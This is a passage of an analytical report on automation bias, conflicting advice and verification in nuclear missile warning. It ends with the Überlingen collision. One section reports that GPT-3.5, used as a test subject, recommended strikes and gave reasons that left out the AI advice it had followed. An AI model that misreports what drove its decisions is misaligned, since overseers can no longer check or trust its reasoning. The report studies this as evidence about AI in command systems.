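Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the gap, which is plausible but unproven. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice, while the civilians managed 52 per cent, which is close to chance and gave them good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but the model also showed no effect of people's background in AI, which counts against the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about the technology.

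The result for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Civilians rejected correct advice in 45.1 per cent of rounds and cadets in 44.4 per cent, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But these appear to be percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. If so, when the advice was correct, people were counted as rejecting it about nine times out of ten, probably because the count includes people who already had the right answer and kept it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their first answer.

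Their historical example of aversion is also doubtful. They write that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and that the crew of Vincennes rejected the identification, but Aegis had recorded only the aircraft's movements and its civilian code.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6), and whether it was labelled a human or an AI made almost no difference. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the ratio is more reliable than the percentages.) The matched civilians hardly responded to either label, but people in the full nine-country sample did switch more often for the well-tested adviser. Horowitz and Kahn also found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with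 a little knowledge of a subject overrate what they know.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of good calibration. The response is sensible, but it only helps if the label is true, and in this experiment the label carried no information. Such labels may not carry much information in real life either. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

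### A simulated nuclear launch decision

An undergraduate thesis tested automation bias in a setting closer to nuclear warning. The 113 participants, most of whom reported no relevant expertise, were given five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI.

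After each of the first four crises, participants learned what North Korea had done. The fifth put them in a position like Petrov's, because the indicators looked fairly reassuring but the "AI" gave a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended a strike.

| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
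| AI that had failed badly in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

The percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so a few different decisions would have changed them a lot. The thesis also had no group with a human adviser, so people may have been deferring to any adviser with a good record. But the effect of the earlier failure fits a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A convincing failure during training might therefore be an easy way to keep crews alert.

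The author then used the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as subjects, running each ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the previously reliable "AI", GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now old, and ten runs is very few. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation didn't mention the advice and described the indicators themselves as alarming. If staff feed one program's warning into another, the second may repeat that warning in what looks like an independent reading of the evidence.

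### When two advisers disagree

The duty officer in the invented case has several sources of advice that conflict. Researchers have studied that situation mainly with much duller tasks.

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 online workers whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone received advice from an AI that was right about 15 of the 20 reviews, and three of the four groups also saw another person's opinion. The second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong (by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations) and when it was right (by 0.14 to 0.22). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Accuracy did not change significantly. The drop in following correct advice was smaller, but it applied to three times as many reviews.

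In a second experiment with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The source made no significant difference, and accuracy fell in two of the four groups that saw second opinions. A third experiment, with 336 people, let participants choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Some of those who asked followed fewer of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only where the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. That is encouraging, though people who choose to ask may also be more careful in other ways.

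These participants probably read very little. Each review had at least 280 words, and the median participant in the first experiment finished all 20 in 176 seconds. Reading them in full would have meant reading more than 30 words a second. The experiment therefore mostly shows how people handle conflicting advice when they have barely looked at the evidence, which may still be relevant to a busy command post.

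#### What one dissenter changes

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. Their 348 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time, and participants working alone 64 per cent.

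On two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with advice from three AIs than with advice from one. On the income task, for example, people with three advisers were right 73.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for people with one. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from that of most of the three AIs.

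| Task | Switched when the AIs' majority was right: all three agreed | Switched when the AIs' majority was right: one dissented | Kept a correct answer when the AIs' majority was wrong: all three agreed | Kept a correct answer when the AIs' majority was wrong: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

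A single dissenter roughly doubled or tripled the share of people who kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong. But it also made people much less willing to accept a correction, the same trade-off Lu and colleagues found. When five AIs split three to two, consulting them did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even split confused people.

#### Agreement reassures, but disagreement may not warn

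Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied a design much closer to sensor fusion. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. An AI model assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed.

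When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed correct verdicts from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but cut the rate at which they rejected wrong ones from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. People treated agreement as confirmation, even though both assessments came from the same model, and ignored disagreement.

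This complicates the case for warning software that displays each sensor's result beside a combined score. Hiding conflict between sensors still seems worse, but a display might need to explain how the conflict affects the combined score's reliability. In this experiment it had no effect on reliability, so participants who ignored it made no mistake. They also received no feedback from which they could have learned whether conflict predicted errors.

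The three sets of experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues gave people two advisers but no combined verdict, so participants had to deal with the conflict themselves. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' experiments always had a combined verdict to rely on, and may have assumed the software had already resolved the disagreement.

### Does one faulty instrument spoil trust in the others?

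*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) distinguishes component-specific trust, where one part's failure may lower trust in that part alone, from system-wide trust, where it may lower trust in the other parts too. A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails might stop using it but still trust the car's other automated systems, or might stop trusting those as well.

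In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) had people monitor eight gauges, each with its own automated aid. Seven aids were always right and one was right 70 per cent of the time. The faulty aid made people use the seven perfect ones less. Its false alarms reduced people's willingness to act on the other aids' alarms, and to relax when those aids were silent, more than its misses did.

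In a 2023 master's thesis, by contrast, three automated tasks differed in appearance and purpose, and when one became less reliable, people lost trust only in that one. People may treat eight gauges as a single machine simply because the gauges are nearly identical. If so, a warning centre has a reason to make its programs look different on the screen, as long as their errors are separate.

The finding about false alarms is worrying for missile warning, because a sensor that reports many false tracks could weaken trust in a better one beside it. In the invented case, the fuel-depot fire is a good reason to doubt the satellite program but not the radar.

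### Explanations, confidence and experience

Letting an officer read a program's reasoning may not help the officer find flaws in it. Mishra and colleagues also tested explanations, which raised the rate at which people followed correct verdicts from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The rate at which people rejected wrong verdicts went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. Explanations therefore made people more accurate overall but no better at finding errors. They described how the software judged the car and gave people no new facts about the car itself.

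Mishra and colleagues cite similar evidence from an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explanations added no further benefit. They also cite an exception, in which inconsistencies within an explanation led people to rely less on wrong answers. A contradiction in the text may be easier to use than a plausible argument, because the reader can check it on the spot.

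Showing people estimates of how likely the AI is to be right has a better record. Mishra and colleagues point to several studies in which such estimates helped people tell good advice from bad. But the estimates have to be well calibrated. In the nuclear thesis, a displayed 67 per cent chance of attack led people towards a needless strike.

Experience with automation seems to change how much people use it more than how they react when it fails. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of earlier research, reports that pilots used an automated aid more than students did, but the two groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed. In another experiment, less reliable data affected pilots' performance but did not measurably change how much they said they trusted the system. A military that only asks its crews whether they trust the software could therefore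 miss effects on their performance.

People also have expectations about what machines are good at. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), which covers experiments with more than 1,100 online workers, reports that a key influence on whether people take advice is whether they already believe its source suits the task. An officer might readily accept a computer's calculation of a flight path but resist its judgement of a foreign leader's intentions. That would often be wise, because the calculation is much easier to test.

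### How far do these results apply to a real crisis?

Measured by accuracy alone, people in some of these experiments trusted the machine too little. Mishra and colleagues' participants were right 61.8 to 66.9 per cent of the time, depending on what they saw. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had followed every machine verdict. When they rejected the machine's advice, it was correct about two-thirds of the time. The researchers also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

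This doesn't mean warning officers should defer more to machines. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but in nuclear warning a false alarm and a miss can do very different amounts of harm. The AI was also right in 70 to 75 per cent of cases in the experiments on conflicting advice, whereas nearly all of the Space Force's missile alarms are false. A habit of doubting the machine that lowers someone's score on film reviews would therefore be right about almost every alarm at a warning station in peacetime.

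The participants in these experiments who most resembled serving warning officers were cadets and pilots, and they resembled national leaders even less. Participants in the experiments on aircraft, film reviews and cars also decided individually, with no commander present. Rank may matter a great deal in practice, as it seems to have done when Carlson accepted Rogers's judgement over his own.

The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure alone. Kahn and colleagues varied the deadline, but they also varied how much of the aircraft participants could see, and their main comparison covers only the easier rounds. In the nuclear thesis, every participant had 105 seconds. Its author argued that a real crisis could either raise or lower trust in automation. The stakes might make leaders more careful, but stress and mental overload tend to make people rely on automation,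 and months of good experience with a system could build far more trust than four practice rounds.

The percentages in this research are therefore a poor guide to how often a crew would accept a false warning. The direction of some effects is more believable, particularly that a second opinion makes people less likely to accept advice, whether good or bad, because this appeared in both Lu and colleagues' experiments and Tsuchiya and Baba's. Armed forces could get better evidence by adding conflicting warnings to ordinary exercises and recording what their crews do, as long as they keep the exercise data off the live system.

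## What can be checked in the minutes available, and how can a state gain more time?

Exercises with conflicting warnings are realistic only if crews get no more time than they would have in a real missile attack. That time depends mainly on distance. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, while one fired between India and Pakistan may take only five minutes.

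### Two time budgets

The table subtracts the time each step takes from the flight time to show how long a leader would have to verify a warning and decide, if the state wanted to fire before the first warhead landed. The American figures come from Blair's timetable. India and Pakistan do not publish such timings, so some figures in the second column come from elsewhere.

| | Russia to the United States | Between India and Pakistan |
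|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 5 min |
| Detection | 1 min | 1 min 50 s |
| Assessment | 3 min | 2 min 30 s |
| Communication with the leader | 6 min | Not counted |
| Sending the order and firing | 10 min | 5 min |
| Allowance for early arrival | 3 min | None |
| Time left | 7 min | None: the steps take 4 min 20 s too long |

The five-minute flight is the shortest that Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia*. According to Scientific American, a radar like one that India imported from Israel could detect a missile and determine its course within 110 seconds of launch. The assessment time is how long American and Soviet crews needed, according to Himal Magazine. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives the firing time, which is the minimum that American planners assumed for a launch sequence.

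Longer missile routes within South Asia still leave too little time. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, which would still be more than two minutes too short. NTI considers it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile landed. By one account, American officers took eight minutes to dismiss the false alarm of November 1979, which is longer than either flight.

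The United States has more time to check a warning than it appears, because technicians can keep checking while officers brief the president. On Blair's figures, they can work from minute 1 to minute 17, provided that somebody can interrupt the briefing with what they find. The president might also have 12 minutes instead of seven if sending the order and firing took only the five minutes that Falcone and colleagues cite, though their figure and Blair's may not cover the same steps. But NTI estimates that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could arrive in about ten minutes, and detection, assessment and communication would use up all of that time.

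India's accidental firing of a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 suggests that a state could not answer every question even with more time. According to Pakistani officials cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, the missile flew for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, the last 3 minutes and 46 seconds over Pakistan. It travelled 70 to 80 kilometres before turning towards the border, so its early course was a poor guide to where it would land. Even perfect tracking could not have shown that the launch was an accident.

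The second incident came during the fighting of May 2025, when India fired a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase. According to NDTV, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile might carry a nuclear warhead. As a politician, he had reason to dramatize the danger, but radar measures a missile's position and speed and cannot show what warhead it carries. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* argues that the main issue in the region is the shrinking time to deliberate when the evidence is ambiguous, rather than the balance of forces.

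### Which checks to make first

A crew can start several checks at once. The table lists them roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are estimates, but in November 1979 officers found within 60 seconds that the raw data contradicted the warning.

| Check | Time needed | Is it independent of the warning? | What it could expose | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Seconds | No, it concerns the same sensor | A broken receiver, a gap in coverage or a system in test mode | The sensor works but has measured sunlight |
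| Number and origin of tracks | Seconds | No, it uses the same data | An impossible attack, such as missiles that have already landed | The false attack looks plausible, or the real one is small |
| Raw data | About a minute | Partly: it bypasses the software but not the sensor | A wrong classification, or a fault in the links between headquarters | Something misled the sensor itself |
| Known tests and exercises | A minute or two, if the crew already has the notices | Mostly | A research rocket or an announced missile test | The notice never arrived, or an attacker uses an exercise as cover |
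| Political context | A minute for known facts, hours for new intelligence | Mostly | An attack that makes no sense, as in 1960 | The attack is a surprise or an accident |
| A second physical principle | Seconds if the other sensor can already detect the missile, up to 15 minutes after launch if it cannot | Yes, if separate software processes the data | Glare, fires and most software faults | An attacker has jammed or destroyed the other sensor |
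| Direct contact with the other side | Minutes to hours | Yes, but the other side has its own interests | An accident or an unauthorised launch | Nobody answers, or the other side lies |

The faster checks are generally less independent. The fastest mostly reuse the sensor that raised the alarm, so they are good at detecting faulty equipment but poor at detecting a false target that closely resembles a missile. The second sensor is the best check on whether a missile exists, but it can't show why someone launched it. Only contact with the other side is likely to reveal quickly that a launch was accidental.

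Some apparent checks only repeat the warning. If the duty officer in the invented case ran the satellite program again on the same data, she would learn only whether it gives the same answer twice. A second program can't correct the first one's classification if it receives that classification instead of the measurements. Checking another headquarters' screen doesn't help either if both screens get their data from the same computer.

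Access to raw data deserves special protection because new software can remove it. In a fictional scenario set in 2028, Falcone and colleagues describe a sergeant who used to compare each warning with his sensor's settings and raw output. New machine-learning tools have removed his access, and he has less than two minutes to report. Their concern is reasonable. They add that a program which correctly reports "no attack" daily will seem more accurate than it is. For example, a program that never reported an attack would have had a perfect record on nuclear attacks so far.

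A check can also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, by the naval officer Frank Nuño and the nuclear scientist Vaughn Standley, describes how two American privates used radar to detect more than 50 aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. They tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the aircraft, but headquarters told them these were friendly B-17 bombers. About a dozen B-17s were due that morning, far fewer than the radar showed. Officers should therefore dismiss a warning as a known flight only if the number of aircraft, their timing and their direction match.

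Nuño and Standley also criticise ground software that issues no alert until several sensors agree. Insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome", because each extra condition makes the software less likely to report a real event. A display can avoid this by reporting the first detection immediately and showing which confirmations are still missing.

### What an AI's stated reasons can and cannot add

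If the officer asks the satellite program why it reported a missile, it may reply that the flash grew and moved as a rocket plume would. The reply tells her which features supposedly led to the warning, but it contains no new measurement. If sunlight produced those features, the explanation is wrong for the same reason as the warning.

The reasons a language model gives may not describe what produced its answer. In the nuclear launch thesis, GPT-3.5 justified strikes without mentioning the advice it had received, so an investigator relying on its reasons would have checked the wrong evidence.

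The program's reasons are still useful as a list of claims to check. If it reports that two satellites detected the plume, an operator can look at the second satellite's data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants were less worried about AI outputs that people could check without time pressure. That favours using AI to prepare material before a crisis over using it to explain an alarm during one.

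In the first minute, a provenance record can reveal more than an explanation. It could show the officer that the language model's rating rests on one intercepted message, or that two alarms came from the same satellite. The display would have to reduce this to a line or two to be readable in time, such as the number of separate sensors and the age of the oldest data. Digital signatures could also show that nobody had altered the data in transit, though not that the sensor had measured a missile.

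Software can also compare a new reading with the examples used in training and flag it if it is too different from all of them. This might help in a case described by Falcone and colleagues, where a program trained mainly on known Russian and Chinese missiles could misclassify a new North Korean one. An officer who saw the flag would know to give the classification little weight and look at the measurements.

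But she could not learn from it whether an attack was under way. A real nuclear attack would probably be unfamiliar too, since developers have no examples of one, so software that discarded unfamiliar readings might discard a real attack. The opposite problem is also possible, because a program trained on simulated attacks might have classified the simulated attack of November 1979 as completely familiar.

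### Faked evidence

So far, the errors have mostly been accidental, but an adversary might also fake the evidence. Deepfakes are images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered to imitate real people and events. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, has argued in Foreign Affairs that deepfakes could convince a leader that a nuclear attack was coming.

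A convincing fake video of a foreign leader ordering an attack could make a single alarm look far more credible, as the crisis did in the earlier calculation, because it would raise the base rate people assume. This could happen without anyone tampering with the warning system. Staff should therefore leave a video out of the estimate until they know where it came from, however realistic it looks.

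Spoofing, which deceives the sensors themselves, can hide real missiles or create false ones, according to Falcone and colleagues. They expect a nuclear rival to prefer hiding missiles, and a weaker state or terrorist group to prefer creating false ones, perhaps to start a war between others. That division seems too neat, since a nuclear rival could also cause false alarms until crews stopped taking them seriously. Attackers might also compromise hardware or software before it is delivered, so two sensors that work on different physical principles would be less independent if they shared a supplier.

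False reassurance is just as possible. Nuño and Standley imagine an adversary persuading operators that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite. Crews who think a surprise attack is very unlikely might readily believe this explanation.

Real footage can mislead as well. On the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026, a video showed a drone hitting a large dome at a US naval base in Bahrain. People claimed that the drone had destroyed a missile-defence radar. The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reported that satellite images instead pointed to communications terminals, which sit inside similar domes. Deepfake detection software would have correctly judged the video to be real, but would not have caught the mistake about what the drone hit.

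### When war removes the second source

The claims about Bahrain were part of a wider effort to work out which American and allied radars Iran had hit. *Iran strikes on US Mideast bases first took out early-warning systems*, an Associated Press investigation carried by The Times of Israel, reports that more than 115 strikes damaged 26 bases and other sites with US equipment between the start of the war and August. The early strikes mainly hit aircraft hangars and systems that detect incoming attacks. US Central Command would not comment on the damage, so most of the evidence comes from satellite images and anonymous officials.

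Several of the radars belonged to THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles.

| Location | The claim | Evidence of damage | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Iran said that it had "completely destroyed" a large fixed warning radar | Satellite images show damage to at least one of its three faces, and later photographs show burnt components | Whether the radar still works |
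| Jordan | Press reports said that Iran had destroyed a THAAD radar | Satellite images show a hit, and the US military was reportedly rushing to replace the radar | There is no official public confirmation |
| United Arab Emirates | The Washington Post reported that Iran had destroyed THAAD radars in Jordan and the Emirates | Satellite images show strikes on radar sites | How many radars were lost |
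| Saudi Arabia | Iran hit a portable radar near Prince Sultan Air Base | Images show a badly charred tent that had sheltered a radar | Whether the radar was inside |
| Bahrain | Iran destroyed a missile-defence radar | Satellite images show extensive damage at the naval base | Whether the domes held radars or communications equipment |

*Iran claims it destroyed US missile tracking radar in Qatar* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a claim that goes further than the public evidence. The Aviationist (2026) examined the later photographs and concluded that they could not show whether the radar was repairable or still partly working. In the Emirates, TWZ initially described the equipment as only possibly damaged. *Iranian strikes damaged 228 US military sites in Middle East* (Gungor, 2026) later summarised the Washington Post's finding that radars there were destroyed. The two reports are two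 months apart, so both may have been accurate when published.

The sources also conflict over Bahrain. The Associated Press wrote that Iran had destroyed enclosures protecting radars at the naval base, but a photo caption in ABC News' copy of the report, *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026), refers to damage to the satellite communications system.

Replacing these radars will be slow. The Army had only 13 of the type hit in Jordan, and TWZ notes that each takes years to procure. Iran also damaged an E-3 Sentry, an aircraft that carries a large radar, at Prince Sultan Air Base on 27 March. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center told Defense News (Scanlon, 2026) that the pattern of strikes on radars, communications, tankers and the E-3 suggested deliberate planning. If she is right, other adversaries could plan similar strikes, and a state should expect to lose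 some of its confirming sensors when it needs them.

#### What Iran's strikes did not remove

These losses affected the defence of the Gulf and its surroundings much more than warning of an attack on the United States. The radar in Qatar belongs to Qatar, although it helps to warn American and allied forces. It is easy to confuse with the radars that guard North America, which have the same model number, AN/FPS-132. The U.S. Space Force's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars* page places the American ones in the United States and in the area of its European Command. The Missile Defense Agency's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars, AN/FPS-132* (2016) lists five sites, in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and England. None was among the places where the Associated Press found damage.

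Iran's strikes therefore did not remove the radar confirmation in Blair's timetable. They probably had an effect within the region, but it is hard to measure. TWZ could not confirm a claim that damaged American radars had delayed warnings of Iranian missiles, and other radars on land and at sea could fill some of the gaps.

In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone attack damaged a radar at Armavir that is part of Russia's early-warning system against ballistic missiles. TWZ warned that losing such radars leaves fewer ways to rule out a false track. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a 2020 CSIS study that included eight crisis exercises with nearly 150 participants, had warned that if the same sensors serve both conventional and nuclear missions, an enemy may attack them for an ordinary military reason and make the other side fear for its nuclear forces.

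If a second radar has been destroyed, an officer has no quick way to test the first alarm. In the crisis example, the second radar's silence would then leave the chance of attack at 50 per cent. Its destruction may raise her estimate, since an attacker has good reason to destroy a radar before firing missiles. But it is poor evidence of a nuclear attack in particular, because the same radar would be a useful target in a conventional war.

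TWZ suggests that new satellites that track missiles throughout their flight could make the system harder to blind. If they also measure infrared light, however, they would share the existing satellites' weakness, so they would not necessarily replace radar as a check.

Governments can also cut off a second source of information. The Associated Press found that satellite companies with US contracts had blocked or delayed the public release of images at the request of US officials. High-quality images of one Kuwaiti base were unavailable from early March until late August. These restrictions may have protected troops, but they also limited what journalists and smaller governments could check.

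### How a state could need less certainty

If verification takes longer than the missile's flight, a state can try to make its decision depend less on the warning. The main obstacle is launch on warning, which sets the deadline for an American decision.

Its supporters think the deadline is worth accepting. The United States adopted the option in 1979, when it feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy its land-based missiles and command posts. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Nuño and Standley quote with approval, argued that keeping some forces ready to launch promptly prevents an adversary from being confident that a surprise strike would disarm the country. The review also claimed that this readiness "maximizes decision time". That is true for a president determined to fire before impact, because forces that needed hours of preparation would require an earlier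 decision, but a president willing to fire after impact has even more time.

Nuño and Standley worry more about hesitation than haste. Operators who have seen many false alarms and scripted exercises may spend the available minutes looking for a harmless explanation. They propose unannounced training that includes cyberattacks and deception. This training would be useful under any policy, since a crew that has to wait for evidence also needs to recognise it.

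#### Forces that can survive an attack

Being able to retaliate later raises the threshold for launching. In the earlier example, the odds of an attack had to exceed 100 to 1 to justify a launch. If submarines or better-protected missiles cut the harm of waiting to a tenth of what it was, the odds would have to exceed 1,000 to 1. Two alarms with independent errors gave odds of about 980 to 1 in the crisis, so they would no longer justify a launch.

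Falcone and colleagues argue that the United States may already have enough protection. They cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American land-based missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. Many Russian silos would by then be empty, so the United States could have more warheads for each remaining target than before. This weakens the original reason for launch on warning, but the surviving missiles would be useless if the attack killed everyone who can authorise a launch or cut the links to the crews.

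#### Waiting for an explosion

The strictest rule would be to retaliate only after confirming a nuclear explosion. Sensors aboard US GPS satellites can detect an explosion's flash, electromagnetic pulse and radiation. Nuño and Standley write that a detonation at the end of an infrared track makes a missile attack unmistakably nuclear. They rate the chance of a false alarm as extremely low, though not zero. A computer error or strange cloud is unlikely to produce false signs of both the track and the explosion.

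A state that waits for an explosion accepts the loss of whatever the first warheads destroy, perhaps including the president. An attacker might also begin with an explosion in space to disrupt satellites and communications. Waiting therefore requires command posts that can survive an attack and a clear line of succession. Even after a detonation, leaders would still need to find out who fired the weapon and whether they meant to.

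India and Pakistan would have so little warning time that they have little alternative to using nuclear weapons only in retaliation for an attack, which is already India's declared policy. *When early warning is no warning* (Mian and colleagues, 2004) went further and proposed that both countries agree not to install nuclear early-warning systems, arguing that these had no significant use and would raise the danger of accidental war. The argument is persuasive if leaders would treat a radar warning as a reason to fire. A radar might still help a cautious leader by showing that a rumoured attack was not happening, but its false alarms would have to be rare enough not to cancel that benefit.

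#### An order the president can cancel

Falcone and colleagues propose a compromise called "decide under attack", which they take from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD. After a warning, the president could order some or all nuclear forces to carry out a delayed attack. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would still retaliate if it proved true and the president died or lost contact. The president might ready submarines and land-based missiles but keep bombers on the ground, to avoid alarming the other side over a false warning.

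The delay would allow time to get radar confirmation, receive reports of explosions and investigate where the missile came from. In Falcone and colleagues' story, the sergeant can also report the alarm at once and keep investigating without fearing that a correction will come too late. They argue that the delay would also deter attackers, because confusing the president for half an hour would no longer prevent retaliation.

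The proposal is most dangerous if nobody can cancel the delayed order. An adversary could fake a convincing attack, wait for the order and then cut communications. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but reply that other channels would still work, because no real warheads had landed, and that the delay would allow time to use them. That may be true, but a false alarm could still end in a nuclear attack because a cancellation message failed to arrive.

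A safer version would make the order lapse unless the crews received separate evidence of nuclear explosions. A communications failure after a false alarm would then prevent a launch instead of allowing one. But the same failure after a real attack might also prevent retaliation, so the links from the detonation sensors to the crews would have to survive the attack. A state should choose between the versions in peacetime, based on which failure it thinks would be worse.

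#### Would AI provide more time?

Supporters of AI in nuclear command often promise leaders more time to decide. On Blair's figures, software that assessed a warning instantly would save three minutes. A president willing to wait until after impact to fire would gain far more, because the deadline at minute 17 would no longer apply. Participants in the 2025 workshop warned that quick AI analysis could push leaders to decide faster, which would use up the time saved. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with simpler technology and changes in doctrine before installing it. According to its report, the United States has no known agreed guidance for that comparison, but researchers could begin the work without classified information.

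## Which should prevail when machines and people disagree?

Even if a state gains time, it may have to act before the evidence is complete, following one source and overriding another. A rule set in advance can at least prevent an argument about which source prevails. Civil aviation adopted such a rule after a machine and a person gave two crews incompatible instructions and 71 people died.

### The Überlingen collision

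Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates every second whether they are about to come too close. At that height it alerts the crew about 48 seconds before the closest point. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that the crews get opposite instructions.

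BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend. At the same moment, TCAS issues an instruction to climb in the Tupolev and one to descend in the Boeing, whose crew obey |
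| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, then gives the wrong position for the Boeing |
| 22 | TCAS issues an instruction to the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report by radio that they are making a TCAS descent. The controller does not notice the message |
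| 8 | TCAS issues an instruction to the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The copilot points it out again |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. His telephone lines were also down for most of that time, so a controller in Karlsruhe who had noticed the danger could not reach him.

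The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either source would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would have done so if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, questioned the descent, and the pilot at the controls briefly pulled back on the control column. About three seconds later, as the controller was repeating his order, the pilot pushed it forward again.

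The rules at the time did not settle whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority", although one of its technical annexes warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such manoeuvres but also described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. American guidance already put TCAS first. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes an almost identical earlier case over Japan in January 2001, when aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided.

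In October 2002, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them. ICAO then clarified its procedures to say that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction (quoted in EUROCONTROL, 2007). The rule still applies. CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version, allows an exception if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. The Swiss aviation office restated the duty to obey in *Resolution advisories* (BAZL, 2025).

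Controllers have to give way as well. *Interaction ATC and Pilots during an ACAS event* (2002) states that a controller who learns of an advisory must not try to change that aircraft's path, and is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft until the crew return to their assigned course. Controllers already had this duty before the collision, but the controller in Zurich did not know about the advisory. BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically. A rule of precedence can fail if the person who must yield does not know that it has taken effect.

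### Why a fixed rule suits pilots better than generals

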